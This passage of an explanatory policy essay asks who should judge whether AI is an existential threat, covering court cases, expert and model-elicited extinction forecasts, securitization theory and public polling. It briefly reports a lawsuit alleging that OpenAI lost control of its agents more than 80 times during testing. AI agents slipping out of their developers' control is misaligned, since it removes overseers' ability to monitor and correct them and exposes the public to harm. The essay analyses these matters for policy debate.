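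The judge's main reason was relevance. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, as quoted in ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and the jury could judge that claim without knowing whether AI would kill anyone. She also pointed out that Musk was building a company in the same field despite his fears.

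She accepted that there were risks and said a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity, NTD reports. Russell was still able to tell the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and people whose attachment to chatbots had led to psychosis. He also covered cybersecurity and misalignment, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*. The jurors heard about extinction anyway, because Musk testified that AI "could also kill everyone".

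A court will rule on whether a model is an existential threat only if someone brings a case that depends on the answer. The closest case so far is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and he wants financial penalties and a court order requiring the company to change how it works (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

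Bonta does not need to prove that humanity could go extinct. He contrasted "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI with what he called the predictable result of putting growth before safety. His case is much easier for a court to judge because the events have already happened and there are records of them. If he wins, a judge could, without considering extinction, impose safeguards that no California regulator can order. But the case is about how OpenAI tests its models, so the judgement might have little bearing on the ones it has released.

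### How far the experts disagree

Courts rely on expert witnesses for technical questions, and governments often rely on experts too. But experts disagree widely about the probability of extinction. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a months-long tournament. AI experts and superforecasters, people with training and a good record in forecasting, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. The tournament figures below come from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

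The figures for AI researchers come from a 2023 survey reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The survey question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity and set no deadline, so the results are not directly comparable with the tournament's.

| Group | Low estimate | Median | High estimate | Share of the group in this range |
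|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 0.25% | 3% | 12% | Middle half |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% | Middle half |
| 1,321 AI researchers in the survey | 0% | 5% | 70% | Middle 90 percent |

The median AI expert in the tournament gave an estimate about eight times as high as the median superforecaster's. Months of argument did little to close the gap, and the institute reported that few people changed their minds even though it paid them to persuade others. A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from fundamental differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

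### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution are both too different to be used to predict whether people will lose control of a superintelligence.

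Another way to estimate the probability is to calculate it from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how people govern them, and no comparable theory exists for either.

Otherwise, the forecaster has to rely on judgement and ask people to trust a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record could not reveal overestimates of very small risks. Suppose two forecasters predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million risk. They differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. With the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts,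 the better forecaster leads by roughly one ten-thousandth of a point per forecast. Luck would hide a lead that small until they had made something like 100 million forecasts. With the Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

The logarithmic score also encourages high estimates of rare dangers. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, while one who assigns 1 percent to an event that never happens gets almost none. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates, and should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

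Several critics have replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability measures how strongly somebody believes something and so can apply to a unique event. This partly misses the point, because Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that nobody has given a good reason for these particular P(doom) estimates.

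Aryeh Englander made a better objection in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the site where the essay appeared. If nobody can estimate the risk, he wrote, then nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that they would increase the risk, both of which Narayanan and Kapoor assert. He also thought that a good policy should do well if the risk is high, as well as if it is negligible, which seems right. The test Narayanan and Kapoor propose would rule out a flood barrier in a town where nobody knew whether a flood was coming, because the barrier would waste money if the town never flooded.

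Their argument still works against anyone who cites a forecast as proof. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent is 380 times the illustrative threshold of 1 in 100,000 for restricting a model, so if it were reliable, the AI experts' higher figure would hardly matter. But if the forecasts are little more than guesses, none of them shows that the risk is above the threshold.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* opens by quoting the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wanted "higher standards of evidence" for apocalyptic predictions than for claims with lower stakes. It is possible to agree with both Sagan and Price's "Big bang, low bar", although they sound like opposites. Someone who predicts the end of the world should have very good evidence before expecting to be believed, but much weaker evidence may justify spending money on an investigation.

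None of these estimates applies to a single deployed model, because they cover every AI system people may build by 2100 or later. Experts are much more useful on narrower questions, such as whether a model can exploit a particular kind of software flaw, because other people can check their answers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasting AI's progress on specific tasks and its effects on the economy, where a forecaster can build a meaningful track record.

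### Asking the models

In November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, put the question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, along with a range, the most likely cause from a list of four and a brief explanation. He ran each query five times and used every reasoning setting the models offered.

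The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. Loss of control over AI was the cause in 88 percent of the answers, and malicious use in almost none.

The answers from the 241 models are not independent evidence, although a headline could easily present them as confessions. Developers trained the models on much of the same writing, which probably includes the survey and its published results. Kauk found that 18 percent of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. He thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, which developers then modify when they train a model to behave well.

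Asking more models adds very little information if their answers have a common origin. If every pair of n answers has a correlation of r, their average is as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers. With 241 models and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, that is about two independent answers.

The more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7 percent at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2 percent at $16. This might reflect more than repetition if stronger models have some knowledge of their own abilities that raises their estimates. But newer models are also generally more capable, and Kauk found no link between release date and the estimate. Larger models may instead have memorized more of what people have written about AI risk.

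To learn more, Kauk suggests checking whether the estimates vary with the models' measured capabilities, and training models on text that leaves out the published estimates. Even with those results, a model's answer of 10 percent would be an estimate of the risk from future AI, not from the model itself.

The study is better evidence of what chatbots tell the public. Someone who asks several chatbots this question will probably get much the same answer from each and may conclude that experts agree on about 10 percent, when experts disagree widely.

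### Calling something an existential threat

In international relations, securitization theory describes what people do when they call something an "existential threat". Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed it in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, often a government, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as a state or a way of life. The speaker then claims the right to respond with emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, censorship or suspending people's rights. This is only an attempt at securitization until the relevant audience accepts it.

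The theory fits Kaufmyn's trial surprisingly well. She declared an emergency and claimed an exemption from trespass law, but her audience, the jury, rejected the claim. In Musk's case, the judge stopped an expert from declaring an emergency to the jury.

The theory also helps explain why the warnings of September 2026 had mixed results. Millions of people read Coxon's post, and the heads of several companies supported slowing down. But Trump, whose acceptance mattered most for emergency action in the United States, rejected the idea. The response was mainly ordinary politics, with bills, committee reports and a voluntary accord. By the theory's standard, nobody has yet securitized AI, even though many people are worried about it.

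The theory is also useful as a warning. If a government persuaded the public that a model threatened human survival, it could seize the model's weights, classify the evidence and prosecute people who published criticism. It could also use the threat to justify secretly building a more powerful model of its own. Anyone who makes the accusation should therefore say which measures it is meant to justify, and for how long.

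But securitization theory deliberately leaves open whether the threat is real. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments persuaded their legislatures that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and went to war, but the weapons did not exist. The engineers who warned about *Challenger*'s seals in 1986 were right but failed to persuade the people in charge. Whether an audience accepts a warning depends largely on who gives it and how frightened people already are, and neither is evidence of what a model can do. A sceptic who calls the extinction debate securitization is therefore describing the politics of the accusation, which does not refute it.

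### Who defines the danger

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that studied existential risk, criticised their own field for letting a small group define the danger. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs:

- Transhumanism holds that there is great value in humans becoming, or being succeeded by, technologically enhanced beings.
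- Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that creates the most well-being, including by bringing more happy people into existence.
- Strong longtermism holds that effects on the distant future can matter more than anything else when people decide what to do.

Few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6 percent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Yet these beliefs influence what counts as an existential catastrophe. Many people would call it a success if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, but under Bostrom's definition this would be a catastrophe, because humanity would never have fulfilled its potential.

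Cremer and Kemp also object that a field whose members claim to speak for humanity gets much of its money from a few billionaires. They borrow a definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that would be unlikely to result from choosing people at random from the population, and conclude that the field is "decidedly elitist". In the 2024 book version, they add that its outlook suits the interests of elites who are themselves contributing to existential risk. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of what an ideal future would be like, and to involve the public in deciding what to do.

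This criticism is weaker when the feared outcome is that everyone dies, since people of almost any moral outlook want to prevent that, but much stronger when someone counts the lives of future people. Counting those lives lowered the illustrative threshold for restricting a model by a factor of more than a million, so a belief that most people may not share could decide whether a model stays available. The criticism also applies to AI companies, where the executives who decide that a model's risk is acceptable are an even smaller group and were not chosen at random either.

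The public's lack of expertise is a good reason to leave the testing of models to specialists, since most voters cannot tell whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen, and a majority can be badly wrong about a technical matter. It is a weaker reason to let specialists decide how much risk everyone should accept, a decision the British committee wanted to leave to elected ministers. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, experts have no special knowledge of the probability of extinction.

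Ordinary people already judge technical evidence when they serve on juries. Cremer and Kemp favour deliberative methods. A government could use one here by choosing a few hundred citizens at random, giving them several weeks with experts from both sides, and asking what level of risk they would accept from a widely used model. The organisers could influence the result through their choice of experts. The process would be far too slow for an emergency, but it could set a limit in advance for officials to apply when a worrying model appears.

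### What the polls say

Opinion polls are quicker but much cruder. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. He also says that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. He does not name the pollsters, and Cremer and Kemp note that answers to questions about extinction depend heavily on how a survey frames them. But wording alone would not easily explain a gap as large as the one between 67 and 2 percent.

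These figures are good evidence that Americans want rules, but much weaker evidence that they think any present model is an existential threat. Respondents may want AI to slow down because of job losses or fraud. They can also easily approve of slower development when the poll question does not mention giving up a chatbot they use every day.

The concern doesn't seem to be most voters' priority. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash in the November 2026 elections. About 20 protesters came to hear Kaufmyn announce her sentence outside San Francisco's City Hall.
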